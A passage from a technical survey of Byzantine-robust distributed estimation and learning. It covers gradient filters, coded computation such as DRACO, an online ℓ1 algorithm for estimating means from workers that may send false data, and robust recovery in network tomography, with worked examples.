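A filter can fail even when the costs are redundant. Suppose five thermometers measure a room at 20 degrees, two are malicious, and the server's estimate is 21. Each honest thermometer sends a gradient of 1, and each malicious one sends −0.9. The norm filter drops the two gradients with the largest norms, which are honest, and adds up the rest to get 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The server then raises its estimate, moving away from 20. The median of the five gradients is 1, which would lower the estimate towards 20.

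The norm filter works with one malicious worker. Each false gradient that passes the filter can displace one honest gradient and cancel another, so the filter needs more than twice as many honest gradients as false ones. If p/n workers measure each of n unknowns directly, the theorem of Liu, Gupta and Vaidya guarantees exact recovery for q < p/(3n), whereas the combinatorial condition allows q < p/(2n).

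They also simulated six workers with two unknowns, one malicious worker and slightly noisy measurements. When the malicious worker reversed its gradient, the estimate ended 0.024 from the honest minimiser with the norm filter and 0.017 with the trimmed mean. Their theorems do not cover this example. The norm filter's guarantee requires a malicious share below about 15%, but one worker in six is nearly 17%. The trimmed mean's guarantee requires a kind of similarity between honest gradients that fails whenever two workers measure in different directions, because one gradient can then be zero while the other is not.

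Noise makes the minimisers of different groups differ slightly, so redundancy holds only approximately. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove that if the minimisers differ by at most ε, an error of at most 2ε is achievable. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below the largest difference between the groups' minimisers. In their simulation this difference was 0.089, so both filters did better than the worst case.

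### Does machine learning have this redundancy?

If all workers draw data from the same distribution and each worker's cost is its expected loss, the costs are identical. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy then holds trivially. Real workers often have different data, such as the photos on different people's phones.

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that redundancy can also come from a model with enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at a common minimum. They prove that the gradient converges to zero if the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average is always at most B² times the squared length of that average, where B² < 1/(60cδ) and c is a constant that depends on the filter.

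The limit on B matters because a common minimum is not enough. If only one honest worker measures an unknown, a malicious worker can send gradients that pull its estimate towards a different value, and the server cannot determine which worker is honest. The workers' data have to overlap to solve this problem; extra parameters do not help. When equally many honest workers measure each of n unknowns directly, B² is n − 1. For the geometric median with bucketing, c is at least 16 in the proof, so with two unknowns the theorem allows fewer than one malicious worker in 960, whereas the combinatorial condition allows almost one in four. The constants in the proof are probably very loose, but the theorem as it stands provides little information about a network of sensors.

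### Building redundancy in

A server that assigns data to the workers can create the redundancy itself. In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) give each piece of data to several workers and recover the exact sum of the gradients in every round. They prove that exact recovery requires an average of at least 2q + 1 copies of each gradient.

When one of three workers is malicious, two copies of each gradient are not enough for the server to recover all the gradients. Suppose the three gradients are 2, −1 and 4, and worker 1 computes the first and second, worker 2 the second and third, and worker 3 the third and first. If worker 1 reports −1 for the second gradient and worker 2 reports 7, one of them is malicious. Both agree with worker 3 on the other gradients, so the server cannot tell which.

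With three copies, every worker computes all three gradients and sends their sum, 5. If the malicious worker sends −500, the server receives 5, 5 and −500 and takes the majority value, 5. This is a repetition code, and it triples the computation. For more workers, Chen and colleagues form groups of 2q + 1, give every member of a group the same gradients to compute, and take a majority vote in each group.

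The second scheme arranges the gradients in a circle. Each worker computes 2q + 1 neighbouring gradients and sends one weighted combination of them. The weights are chosen so that 2q linear checks equal zero when every message is correct, just as FC = 0 removed the unknown vector from a fixed set of readings. The server uses the checks to identify the workers that sent incorrect messages, then computes the sum of the gradients from the remaining messages. With three workers, this scheme also reduces to a repetition code.

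Either way, training produces the same model as it would without an attack. This holds for any model, even if different workers send false gradients in each round. In a test with 45 workers, five of them adversarial, computing the gradients for a large image-recognition network took about 21 seconds per round instead of 1.7. The whole round took 68 seconds, compared with 254 for the geometric median, 212 of them spent combining the gradients. Much of this advantage depended on how the software computed the median. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a later approximation in which each iteration takes time proportional to the number of workers.

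Data, Song and Diggavi encode the data instead of the gradients. This suits linear regression, where computing a gradient means multiplying the data matrix and its transpose by vectors. Suppose the server needs the products of two data rows, d_1 and d_2, with the current estimate. It can give four workers the rows d_1, d_2, d_1 + d_2 and d_1 − d_2, one each. This is the code from the earlier four-sensor example, so the server can use the same two checks to identify and correct a single false result.

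The four workers perform four multiplications instead of two, whereas computing each product three times would take six. In general, p workers that each return one number can protect at most p − 2q products, so this kind of code needs a redundancy of at least p/(p − 2q). For 15 workers, five of them malicious, this minimum is 3, compared with 11 for *DRACO*. This does not contradict the bound of Chen and colleagues, because multiplying by a sum of rows takes no more computation than multiplying by one row. The saving relies on results that are linear in the data, and the gradients of a neural network are not linear in the data.

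### What followed

The experiments on training date from 2018 to 2021 and used data sets that are small by today's standards. Later work, such as *ProDiGy*, has focused on settings where the server cannot assign the data. Roy and colleagues (2026) consider sensors that each observe a single combination of the unknowns and report one at a time. Coding does not work there because a sensor cannot compute combinations involving other sensors' measurements, and bucketing needs all the workers to report in the same round. Roy and colleagues instead analyse the algorithm of Ganesh and colleagues, which relies on the ℓ1 condition.

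## Estimating a mean from workers that may lie

The algorithm of Ganesh and colleagues estimates the mean of a random vector X, which is now the unknown vector x. No worker observes x directly. Each time worker i takes a measurement, it records a single number c_i·X from a new sample of X, and the mean of this number is c_i·x. With thermometers in two rooms and the duct between them, X would be the room temperatures at one moment and x their long-run averages.

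If the server already had the exact average of every honest worker's samples, the problem would be y = Cx + e, and the ℓ1 decoder would recover x under the ℓ1 condition. Instead, the server has to learn these averages while it estimates x. At each step it picks one of the p workers uniformly at random and asks for a new sample. An honest worker sends one, but a malicious worker can send any number, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The set K of malicious workers is fixed and has at most q members, but the server keeps returning to every worker, so there is no limit on how many times each malicious one can send false data.

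Querying one worker at a time keeps slow or disconnected machines from holding up the others. Most of the filters in the last section compare gradients from many workers in the same round, so they have to wait for the slowest one. Ganesh and colleagues found only four earlier methods that relax this requirement. One discards many correct updates during an attack, two need clean data on the server, and the fourth still waits for groups of workers to report.

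### Two updates per query

The server stores an estimate x̂ of the mean and a running average ŷ_i for each worker. When it queries worker i at step t and receives the number r, it makes two updates:

x̂ ← x̂ + α_t · sign(ŷ_i − c_i·x̂) · c_i

ŷ_i ← ŷ_i + β_t · (r − ŷ_i)

The sign is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero. The step sizes α_t and β_t shrink as t grows.

Suppose the workers are five thermometers in one room, the estimate is 18 degrees, and the third thermometer's running average is 19.6. With α_t = 0.1 and β_t = 0.2, a new reading of 21 moves the estimate to 18.1 and the running average to 19.88. A false reading of a million would raise the running average to about 200,000, but the next query to that thermometer would move the estimate by no more than 0.1.

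The first update is a small downhill step on |ŷ_i − c_i·x̂|, one of the p terms whose sum the ℓ1 decoder minimizes. So the server runs the ℓ1 decoder one term at a time, on data that become more accurate over time.

The method uses the sign of the difference between the running average and the estimate, because the signs from single samples would lead it to the median instead of the mean. If a sample is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, its mean is 1 and its median is 0. At an estimate of 0.5, nine samples in ten would push the estimate down, and it would settle at 0. The running average approaches 1, so it pushes the estimate up.

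Thoppe's *Distributed Network Tomography* presents a variant in which each worker keeps its own running average. The server sends x̂ to the worker, which returns only the sign. This reduces communication and limits a malicious worker to choosing a sign.

### Where the ℓ1 condition enters

Let z = x̂ − x be the current error, and assume for now that the honest workers' running averages are exact. A query to an honest worker i then moves x̂ by −α_t sign(c_i·z) c_i, which lowers ½‖z‖² by about α_t|c_i·z|. A query to a malicious worker can raise it by at most the same amount, because all the worker controls is the sign. Let K contain q workers, including all the malicious ones. Averaged over the server's random choice, the change in ½‖z‖² is at most

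(α_t/p) · (Σ_{i in K} |c_i·z| − Σ_{i not in K} |c_i·z|).

Under the ℓ1 condition, this is negative for every nonzero z, so the squared distance to the true mean tends to fall no matter what signs the malicious workers produce or how often they change them.

By the definition of the margin η, the expression above is at most −α_t η‖z‖, so the distance to x shrinks by at least η per unit of step size. With five thermometers, two of them malicious, three push the estimate towards the true value and two can push it away. The net push is one out of five, so η = 0.2. With only one malicious thermometer, the net push is three out of five, so η = 0.6.

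This calculation ignores the length of the steps. A step of length α_t‖c_i‖ also adds ½α_t²‖c_i‖² to ½‖z‖², so progress is certain only while ‖z‖ exceeds α_t max‖c_i‖²/(2η). For the thermometers with two malicious workers and a step size of 0.01, this threshold is 0.025 degrees. The step sizes must therefore shrink to zero, but their sum must be infinite, or the estimate might stop before it reaches x.

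The sum of disagreements can rise even though the server is taking downhill steps on it. The natural proof would show that the sum falls, but Ganesh and colleagues report that they could not verify this, so they use the squared distance to the true mean. For example, take five workers with rows (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, −1) and (5, 0), which satisfy the ℓ1 condition for q = 1, and let the fifth worker be malicious. If the error is z = (0.1, 1), the absolute values |c_i·z| add up to 4.5. Suppose the server queries each worker once with a step size of 0.02, and the fifth pushes the wrong way. The error becomes (0.2, 0.92) and the sum rises to 4.68, while the distance to the true mean falls from 1.00 to 0.94.

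### Why the proof needs a differential inclusion

When the steps are small, the randomness in the choice of workers averages out, and x̂ approximately follows a smooth path. The usual analysis, which describes the path by a differential equation, does not apply here because it requires the velocity to depend only on position and to vary continuously. The velocity here also depends on what the malicious workers do, which can differ each time x̂ passes the same point, and the honest workers' signs jump from −1 to 1 as c_i·x̂ passes c_i·x.

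A differential inclusion assigns a set of permitted velocities to each position. *Convergence of Decentralized Stochastic Subgradient-based Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex functions* (2024) defines its solutions as the paths whose velocity stays in the permitted set. Many solutions may start from the same point. Ganesh and colleagues let each malicious worker contribute any value between −1 and 1, and allow an honest worker the same range at the point where its sign jumps. They prove that every solution ends at x, so the result covers all possible behaviour of the malicious workers.

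Suppose there are five thermometers and the estimate is below the true temperature. If two thermometers are malicious, the velocity can be anything from 0.2 to 1, so the estimate always rises towards the truth and the attackers control only how fast. If three are malicious, the range is −0.2 to 1, and the attackers can drive the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth because the step sizes have an infinite sum.

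This explains the simulation mentioned earlier, in which the algorithm converged against two adversaries out of five but not against three. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the ℓ1 condition is sufficient and necessary for their algorithm, and remains necessary even without noise. The server has an endless supply of samples, which reduces the noise but doesn't raise the number of malicious workers it can tolerate.

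### Why there are two step sizes

The argument so far assumes that the honest workers' running averages are exact. If an honest worker's average is off by δ, its sign can be wrong only when |c_i·z| is at most δ. A wrong sign can add as much as |c_i·z| where an exact average would give a reduction of |c_i·z|, so the difference is at most 2δ per unit of step size. Errors in the averages are therefore harmless while x̂ is far from x, but x̂ can get close to x only once the averages are accurate.

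The 2023 proof deals with this by making α_t shrink faster than β_t, so that the averages move quickly compared with the estimate. For example, α_t = 1/t and β_t = 1/t^0.6 satisfy its conditions. After 10,000 queries, α_t is 0.0001 and β_t is about 0.004, or 40 times larger. In the long run, x̂ hardly moves while the honest averages settle, so the proof can replace those averages with their limits. The proof also needs a separate argument that x̂ stays bounded until then.

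This ordering makes the proof easier, but convergence does not require it. An honest worker's average approaches c_i·x no matter how quickly x̂ moves. Roy and colleagues reverse the order, using α_t = 1/√(t+1) and β_t = 1/(t+1), and still prove convergence. They keep x̂ from growing without bound by moving it back to the nearest point of a bounded convex region known to contain x whenever it leaves that region.

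### How fast the estimate converges

Roy and colleagues measure the error of an estimate by

f(x̂) = (1/p) · (|c_1·(x̂ − x)| + … + |c_p·(x̂ − x)|).

For identical thermometers this is just |x̂ − x|, and in general it is at least η‖x̂ − x‖. They prove that after T queries the expected value of f is at most a constant divided by √T. The result applies to a weighted average of the later estimates, for example those from the second half of the run, because single estimates keep jumping back and forth. (Roy and colleagues write n for the number of queries, which is the number of unknowns here.)

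In general, no method can improve on the 1/√T rate, even if every worker is honest. The average of T noisy samples has an error of this order. Roy and colleagues point out that 1/√T is also the best possible rate for a large class of optimisation methods on functions with corners, such as sums of absolute values.

The attackers affect the constant, through the factor

κ = 1 + 2q · max‖c_i‖ / (pη).

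To see where it comes from, write S_in for the sum of |c_i·z| over K and S_out for the sum over the other workers. If everyone were honest, the progress towards x would be proportional to S_out + S_in. With malicious workers, it is still at least proportional to S_out − S_in. The first divided by the second is

1 + 2S_in / (S_out − S_in).

S_in is at most q · max‖c_i‖ · ‖z‖, and S_out − S_in is at least pη‖z‖, so the ratio is at most κ. An attack can therefore slow the average progress by at most a factor of κ. Without malicious workers, κ = 1.

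For p identical workers, the formula reduces to p/(p − 2q). The table also includes the rescaled four-sensor example from earlier and a four-worker matrix used by Ganesh and colleagues.

| Workers | Malicious | Margin η | Factor κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| five identical, row 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| five identical, row 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 0.10 | 5.8 |
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2), (−2, 1) | 1 | 0.11 | 11 |

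In the last row, one malicious worker out of four can remove ten elevenths of the progress when the error points in the direction (1, 2). The values |c_i·z| are then 2, 4, 5 and 0, so honest workers would contribute 11 in total, but if the third worker is malicious, the net contribution is 6 − 5 = 1. The last two matrices have almost the same margin but very different factors, because η depends on the units of the rows and κ does not. The four original sensors, before the division by √2, have η = 0 and therefore no finite κ.

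In the published bound, κ multiplies only the term that depends on the distance between the starting point and x. But the derivation multiplies a whole inequality by κ, so κ should also multiply the noise and step-length terms. With this correction, the rate is still 1/√T, but an attack increases the bound somewhat more than the paper states.

The bound is a better guide to the rate than to actual waiting times. For five thermometers, two of them malicious, and a true temperature up to 10 degrees from the starting estimate, the starting-distance term alone is 4,000/√T when the server averages the second half of the estimates, so it drops below one degree only after 16 million queries. But with step sizes of 1/√t, accurate averages and a net push of 0.2, the estimate covers 10 degrees in about 625 queries. Roy and colleagues note that a server with more information about the problem could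 choose step sizes that give better constants.

### Does adding honest workers slow it down?

In the bound for one query at a time, the noise term grows like √p when q is fixed. It does not grow if all workers report at every step. *Adversary-Resilient Distributed Estimation using Intermittent and Heterogeneous Data* (Thoppe, Dhankshiru and colleagues, 2024), which gives an earlier version of the result, describes some slowdown as inevitable when data arrive sporadically. Each worker does report less often when there are more workers, so its own average is less accurate.

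But the proof adds up the errors of different workers without allowing for their partial cancellation. Suppose the workers measure the same quantity with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. After T queries in total, each worker's average has an error of about σ√(p/T). The median of these p averages is more accurate by a factor of about √p, so for fixed q its error is of order σ/√T, however many workers there are. This agrees with a lower bound for identical workers quoted in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024). In the present notation, and ignoring logarithms, an error of ε requires at least on the order of (1 + q²/p)/ε² samples in total, which does not increase with p. The factor of √p therefore seems to be an artifact of the proof, at least for identical workers.

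The 2026 version of the algorithm also adds some noise of its own. The 2023 version updates only the reporting worker's average. The 2026 version shrinks all the averages slightly at each query and, to compensate, counts the reporting worker's sample p times. With β_t = 1/(t+1), the server divides each worker's total by the expected number of queries instead of the actual number. After 100 queries to five thermometers in a room at 20 degrees, the expected number is 20 per thermometer. A thermometer that happens to have supplied 25 readings gets an average of 25 degrees, even if its readings are perfect. The resulting error is typically 4 degrees after 100 queries and 0.4 degrees after 10,000. Dividing by the actual number of readings would remove it.

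### The experiment with seven workers

Roy and colleagues compared their algorithm with filters in a simulation with seven workers and four unknown means between 5 and 14. The matrix C comes from a model of delays in a computer network. The noise in each entry of X has a standard deviation of 100, so a worker whose row has length one needs about 10,000 samples to get its average within 1 of the true value. Worker 7 is always malicious. It knows the gradients of the other six and chooses its report to bring its own gradient as close as its row allows to their mean plus one standard deviation.

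The baselines were Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and one other filter. When all workers reported at every step, each baseline was tested with and without bucketing in groups of up to three. When one worker reported at a time, the server used buffering: it divided the workers into fixed groups of up to three and applied the filter only after every group had reported. All results are averages over ten runs.

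The ℓ1 algorithm matched or beat the other methods in every scenario. The results were close when all workers reported together, but the ℓ1 algorithm was clearly ahead when they reported one at a time. This gap is plausible because a buffered filter often has to wait before updating, while the ℓ1 algorithm updates after every report. However, the comparison has several weaknesses.

The experiment covers one matrix, one malicious worker and one attack, of a type designed to get past filters by staying within the normal spread of honest gradients. A different attack, in which worker 7 always pushes x̂ away from the true mean, does the most damage to the ℓ1 algorithm. The theorem covers that attack, but the experiment does not measure how well the algorithm performs against it.

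Grouping also weakens the filters when there are so few workers. Seven workers in groups of up to three give three group averages. Worker 7 corrupts one of them, so the corrupted share of the filter's inputs rises from one seventh to one third. With one of three inputs corrupted, Krum has no nearest neighbours left to compare.

The rival methods also minimise a different function, the sum of squared disagreements. Roy and colleagues chose it because filters normally come with guarantees for such smooth functions, but it makes the step sizes hard to compare. In one pair of tests, all methods used steps of 1/√(t+1), and in another they multiplied C by 10 "to artificially add heterogeneity". This makes the gradients of the squared terms 100 times as large, but the ℓ1 steps only 10 times as large. A rival method with its step sizes divided by 100 would produce the same updates as before. The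 ℓ1 algorithm's lead in these tests may therefore come more from step sizes that no longer suited the rivals than from any difference between the workers.

The comparison omits a more direct method, in which the server averages each worker's reports and runs the ordinary ℓ1 decoder on the averages at the end. If the honest workers' averages are within δ of their true values, then by the earlier bound for small errors the estimate is within 2δ/η of x. Since δ shrinks like 1/√T, this method achieves the same rate as the online algorithm and doesn't require choosing α_t. The online algorithm's advantage is that it needs very little computation per report and always has an estimate available, whereas the decoder has to solve a linear program each time an estimate is needed.

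### What the guarantee depends on

The server must know C. If it has the wrong row for an honest worker, that worker's average approaches a number that does not fit x, and the worker counts towards the limit q as if it were malicious. C must also satisfy the ℓ1 condition, which a designer can ensure only if they can choose what the workers measure. Thoppe lists designing C automatically as an open problem.

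Small systematic errors in honest workers do less harm. Ganesh and colleagues sketch an extension to samples with a bounded error that never averages out. The argument about wrong signs suggests that if no honest average is off by more than B in the long run, the distance to x keeps falling until it is at most 2B/η, the same bound as for the ℓ1 decoder.

The guarantee also requires the same workers to be malicious throughout. As with the local filters for the vehicle, a false report distorts a running average long after the attack ends, and here the shrinking step sizes make the effect last much longer. If a thermometer sends a single reading of a million after 1,000 correct readings of 20 degrees, its running average is still about 10 degrees too high after 99,000 more correct readings. An attacker who does this once to each of three thermometers out of five, one after another, can mislead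 the server for a long time, even though only one thermometer is malicious at a time. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies training methods for attackers who switch between workers.

The method also assumes that the true mean stays constant and that every worker is equally likely to report next. The first assumption is needed because running averages with shrinking step sizes respond more and more slowly to change. Thoppe names tracking a changing mean as another open direction. The second is needed because, if the server instead accepted reports as they arrived, two malicious thermometers that each reported twice as often as each of the three honest ones would send four reports for every three honest reports.

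### From means to machine learning

Each worker in this algorithm measures one fixed combination of the unknowns. Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, remove this restriction and apply the idea to training a model. The vector x̂ now holds the model's parameters, and the server wants to minimise a loss function. It gives each worker a fixed list of directions. For a chosen direction a, an honest worker reports how fast the loss changes as the parameters move along a. It can calculate this from a gradient, or estimate it from two values of the loss:

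(loss(x̂ + λa) − loss(x̂ − λa)) / (2λ),

where λ is a small number. The server keeps a running average for every pair of worker and direction, and moves x̂ along a by a fixed amount, downhill according to the sign of that average.

Let A_i be the matrix whose columns are the directions of worker i. The ℓ1 condition becomes

Σ_{i in K} ‖A_iᵀz‖_1 < Σ_{i not in K} ‖A_iᵀz‖_1

for every nonzero z and every set K of at most q workers. With one direction per worker, this is the original condition. With several, it has the same form as the condition of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi for sensor histories, with r = 1.

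In the proof, the gradient of the loss replaces z. Honest workers report the slope along their directions, so their signs point downhill, and the condition ensures that the malicious workers cannot outweigh them. The order of the step sizes now matters because the running averages have to track slopes that change whenever x̂ moves, whereas the mean was constant. The method also tolerates reports calculated from an outdated x̂, provided that very long delays are rare.

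Paul and colleagues prove that the parameters approach the set of points where the gradient is zero, which for a neural network need not be minima. If workers report slopes computed from gradients, the average size of the gradient shrinks almost as fast as T^(−1/4), the best possible rate for this kind of problem even without attackers. If they report differences between two loss values with independent noise, the rate is close to T^(−1/6).

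In their experiment, 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, trained a small network with 79,510 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using only values of the loss. The table shows how long the new method and the fastest of six buffered filters took to reach 85% accuracy on the test digits, and the new method's best accuracy.

| Attack | New method | Fastest filter | Best accuracy of new method |
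|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 s | 417 s | 89.6% |
| Imitation of honest spread | 70 s | 604 s | 86.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 35 s | 446 s | 88.6% |
| Constant values | 51 s | 480 s | 89.0% |
| Reversed signs | 120 s | 566 s | 86.9% |

Most of this advantage comes from updates that take less work. The new method changes 64 parameters at a time, whereas the filters rebuild a gradient with 79,510 entries and wait for every buffer to fill. Paul and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable when the methods use the same number of loss evaluations. Under the imitation attack, the coordinate-wise median reached 86.6% accuracy, slightly more than the new method.

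The experiment also uses little of the theory. Each worker's directions are the individual parameters, so all workers can measure the same directions and the ℓ1 condition requires only an honest majority. The running averages probably had little effect. There are about 4 million pairs of worker and parameter, and the total budget was 1.28 million evaluations. If each estimate took two evaluations, the server obtained 640,000 estimates, or about one for every six pairs. Most averages would then have contained at most one estimate. Storing an average for every pair would also take a lot of memory for a large model, although giving each worker only a few directions would reduce the amount.

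The main restriction is that all honest workers must evaluate the same loss function, up to random noise. In the original problem, the workers could measure different things because all their measurements depended on one vector x. Workers that train on their own data usually have different losses with different minima, so the error floor from the last section applies. Paul and colleagues leave this case for future work.

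Roy and colleagues also suggest further research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Other approaches already exist in that area. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* filters the gradients that workers send while learning a task together. A group of p workers still learns about p times as fast as one worker when up to about √p of them are malicious, consistent with the lower bound above. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) studies Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action, and reports a nearly optimal gain from collaboration despite adversarial agents.

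## Network delays: what can be recovered when the conditions fail

A network operator can easily time a packet from one end of a network to the other, but often can't measure the delay on each link along the way. Network tomography infers the link delays from the end-to-end delays. *Network Tomography* (2007) traces the idea to a 1996 paper by Vardi on the related problem of estimating the traffic between each pair of endpoints from the traffic on each link.

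The delay of a path is the sum of the delays of its links. If x contains the mean link delays, row c_i has a 1 for every link on path i and a 0 for every other link. Packet loss also fits this model if we take logarithms, because the shares of packets that get through each link multiply along a path. Bandwidth does not fit because, as *Neural Network Tomography* (2020) explains, the bandwidth of a path is the minimum of its links' bandwidths, not their sum.

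A compromised router may report false delays for the paths it measures. The limit q counts falsified paths, so an attacker who controls just one router that measures three paths can falsify three readings.

### Seven paths and eight links

Roy and colleagues use a network with eight links and seven measured paths. Its path-link matrix P has seven rows and eight columns, so Pz = 0 for some nonzero z. The link delays x and x + z therefore produce the same seven path delays. In the simplest case, two links lie on exactly the same paths, and delays of 3 and 5 milliseconds on those links produce the same path delays as 4 and 4.

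Roy and colleagues conclude that the mean link delays can't be recovered even without an attacker. This is true if the operator uses only the mean path delays, but the full distribution of the path delays contains more information. Thoppe (2012), in *Generalized Network Tomography*, assumes that the link delay distributions belong to a broad family. The operator can then find the distribution of every link's delay to any desired accuracy, provided that the measurements are honest and no two links lie on exactly the same paths.

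### Recovery through added structure

To make recovery possible from the means alone, Roy and colleagues assume that the five links at the edge of the network have the same mean delay, which they call a standard assumption. This leaves four unknowns, the common edge delay and the delays of the other three links. If w is the vector of these four numbers, then x = Sw for a known 8 × 4 matrix S, and the readings are

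y = PSw + e.

The 7 × 4 matrix PS now replaces C. Its row for path i contains the number of edge links on the path, followed by a 0 or 1 for each of the other three links. Roy and colleagues state that this matrix satisfies the ℓ1 condition, and they used it with one malicious worker in the simulation in the last section. No matrix of this size can correct two attacks, because (7 − 4)/2 is only 1.5.

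The assumption helps because any two candidates that satisfy it differ by a vector z with five equal edge entries, so the recovery conditions have to hold only for those z.

If the assumption is only approximately true, the estimate has an error that more samples will not remove. Suppose each edge link's mean is within 1 millisecond of the common value and no path uses more than two edge links. Each path reading is then off by at most 2 milliseconds, so by the earlier bound for small errors, the ℓ1 estimate of w is within 4/η milliseconds of the truth.

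A large violation of the assumption that edge links share a common delay can look like an attack. Suppose one edge link is 50 milliseconds slower than the others and lies on only one measured path. The decoder treats that path's reading as false and assigns the link the common delay, so the operator doesn't learn that the link is slow. If an attacker also falsifies the reading from another path, two readings deviate from the model and the guarantee for one attack no longer applies.

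One can instead assume that only a few links are slow. *Reflective Network Tomography Based on Compressed Sensing* (2015) treats the small delays on all other links as zero, which makes x sparse. If at most k links are slow, two candidates for x differ on at most 2k links. Correcting q attacks then requires Pz to have more than 2q nonzero entries only for nonzero z with at most 2k nonzero entries. Every link must still lie on more than 2q measured paths.

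### What survives q attacks

Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025), in *What can be recovered under sparse adversarial corruption?*, make no assumptions about C or x and ask what the receiver can find out. They call a property of x robust if it is the same for any two vectors that could have produced the same readings with at most q attacks each.

A weighted sum a·x could be, for example, the delay of one link or the total delay of three. Two vectors that differ by z can produce the same readings exactly when Cz has at most 2q nonzero entries. The sum a·x is therefore robust if and only if a·z = 0 for every such z.

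Each of these z gives zero on all the rows that remain after some 2q rows are deleted. So for every choice of 2q rows to delete, a·z must be zero whenever z gives zero on the remaining rows. By linear algebra, this holds exactly when a is a weighted sum of the remaining rows, which means it lies in their row space. Hence a·x is robust exactly when a lies in the row space of the remaining rows whichever 2q rows are deleted, and the robust subspace R is the intersection of all these row spaces. Equivalently, a·x is robust if honest readings would still determine it after the loss of any 2q of them.

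Let U be the matrix that projects a vector onto R, so that Ux is the point of R closest to x. Every robust property, whether a weighted sum or nonlinear, can be calculated from Ux. To prove this, let g be any robust property, and let z_1 and z_2 each change at most 2q readings. Then g(x) = g(x + z_1) because x and x + z_1 can be confused, and g(x + z_1) = g(x + z_1 + z_2) for the same reason. So g(x) = g(x + z_1 + z_2), even if z_1 + z_2 changes more than 2q readings. Sums of such steps reach every vector that has the same projection as x, and no others, so g depends only on Ux.

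If the combinatorial condition holds, R is the whole space and Ux = x. The condition fails in an example adapted from Halder and colleagues, which has four unknowns. Let s be the average of the first two and t the average of the last two, and let the five uncorrupted readings be s, t, s + t, s and t. Any three readings include at least two different quantities, which determine both s and t. Both averages can therefore be recovered even if one reading is corrupted.

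If x = (2, 4, 1, 9), the uncorrupted readings are 3, 5, 8, 3 and 5, and Ux = (3, 3, 5, 5). If an attacker changes the 8 to 100, the receiver can still find the averages 3 and 5. But even without an attack, the receiver can't tell from the readings whether the first two unknowns are 2 and 4 or 3 and 3.

Similarly, in a power grid, the true value of a meter's reading is robust exactly when the meter's security index exceeds 2q. In the earlier four-bus example, the two flow meters between buses 1 and 2 each have an index of 3. The operator can therefore recover the angle x_2 under any single attack, although x_3 and x_4 may be lost.

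### A network with three robust quantities

Halder and colleagues apply this to a small network in which an attacker may falsify one path measurement. The robust subspace has three dimensions. The operator can recover the delays of links 3 and 5 and the sum of the delays of links 4, 6 and 7, but no method can guarantee recovery of any other link's delay. The three links in the sum are not all connected to one another, so an operator who looked only for well-measured connected parts of the network would miss the sum. If the attacker can falsify two path measurements, no method can guarantee recovery of any link's delay or any linear combination of the delays.

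They also give each link a robustness score, the corresponding diagonal entry of U. The score is 1 if the link's delay is robust and 0 if the link appears in no robust sum. Links 4, 6 and 7 each score 1/3, because U replaces each of their delays with the average of the three.

A robust sum of delays can be useful even if the individual delays are unknown. Delays cannot be negative, so if links 4, 6 and 7 have a total delay of 12 milliseconds, none of them can exceed 12 milliseconds. An operator looking for a link with a delay of 50 milliseconds can rule out all three.

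### All or nothing for Gaussian matrices

A longer version of the paper, revised in July 2026, proves that Gaussian matrices never give partial recovery. With probability one, all of x is robust if q ≤ (p − n)/2, and no part of it is robust if q is larger. For example, with 20 readings of 10 unknowns, all of x is robust to five attacks, but no part of it is robust to six.

The first half is the generic limit from the section on fixed measurements. For the second half, let k = p − 2q be the number of rows left after the deletion, and suppose k is less than n. Take any k + 1 rows, which are linearly independent with probability one. If a is in the robust subspace, it is a weighted sum of any k of these rows, so it can be written with any one of the k + 1 rows left out. Because the rows are independent, the weights are unique, so every weight must be zero and a = 0.

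A designer who can't protect everything may therefore prefer a matrix that protects some unknowns better than others. Five Gaussian readings of two unknowns protect both unknowns if one reading is attacked, but neither if two are. If all five readings measure only the first unknown, the receiver can recover it despite two attacks but learns nothing about the second unknown.

Halder and colleagues draw rows at random, with repetition, from the 512 mutually orthogonal rows of a discrete cosine transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves. Each row measures the strength of one wave, and that strength is robust to q attacks exactly when its row appears more than 2q times. In one simulation with 3,600 readings, only one of the 512 strengths was robust to eight attacks, and none was robust to nine. Each row appeared about seven times on average, but the random draw spread the copies unevenly.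 Seven copies of every row would need only 3,584 readings and would make all 512 strengths robust to three attacks.

### The cost of finding the robust subspace

Halder and colleagues give an exact algorithm for computing the robust subspace. For every way of deleting 2q rows, it computes the projection onto the null space of the remaining rows, then adds these projections together. The robust subspace is the null space of the sum.

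For seven paths and one attack, there are only 21 ways to delete two rows, but larger networks soon have too many to check. Halder and colleagues prove that finding the robust subspace is NP-hard in general. The subspace is the whole space exactly when the combinatorial condition holds, so a fast method for finding it would also check that condition, which is already NP-hard. Fast methods exist for special matrices. With repeated orthogonal rows, counting the copies of each row is enough, and for a Gaussian matrix the subspace depends only on p, n and q.

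The subspace depends only on C and q, so an operator can compute it once and reuse it until the measured paths change. Recovering Ux from a particular list of readings is a separate task.

### What the two decoders keep

Every answer x̂ that the ℓ0 decoder can return has the correct projection, Ux̂ = Ux, even if x̂ itself is wrong. The true x disagrees with at most q readings, so x̂ does too. Their predictions therefore differ on at most 2q readings, so x̂ − x is one of the vectors that leave every robust property unchanged.

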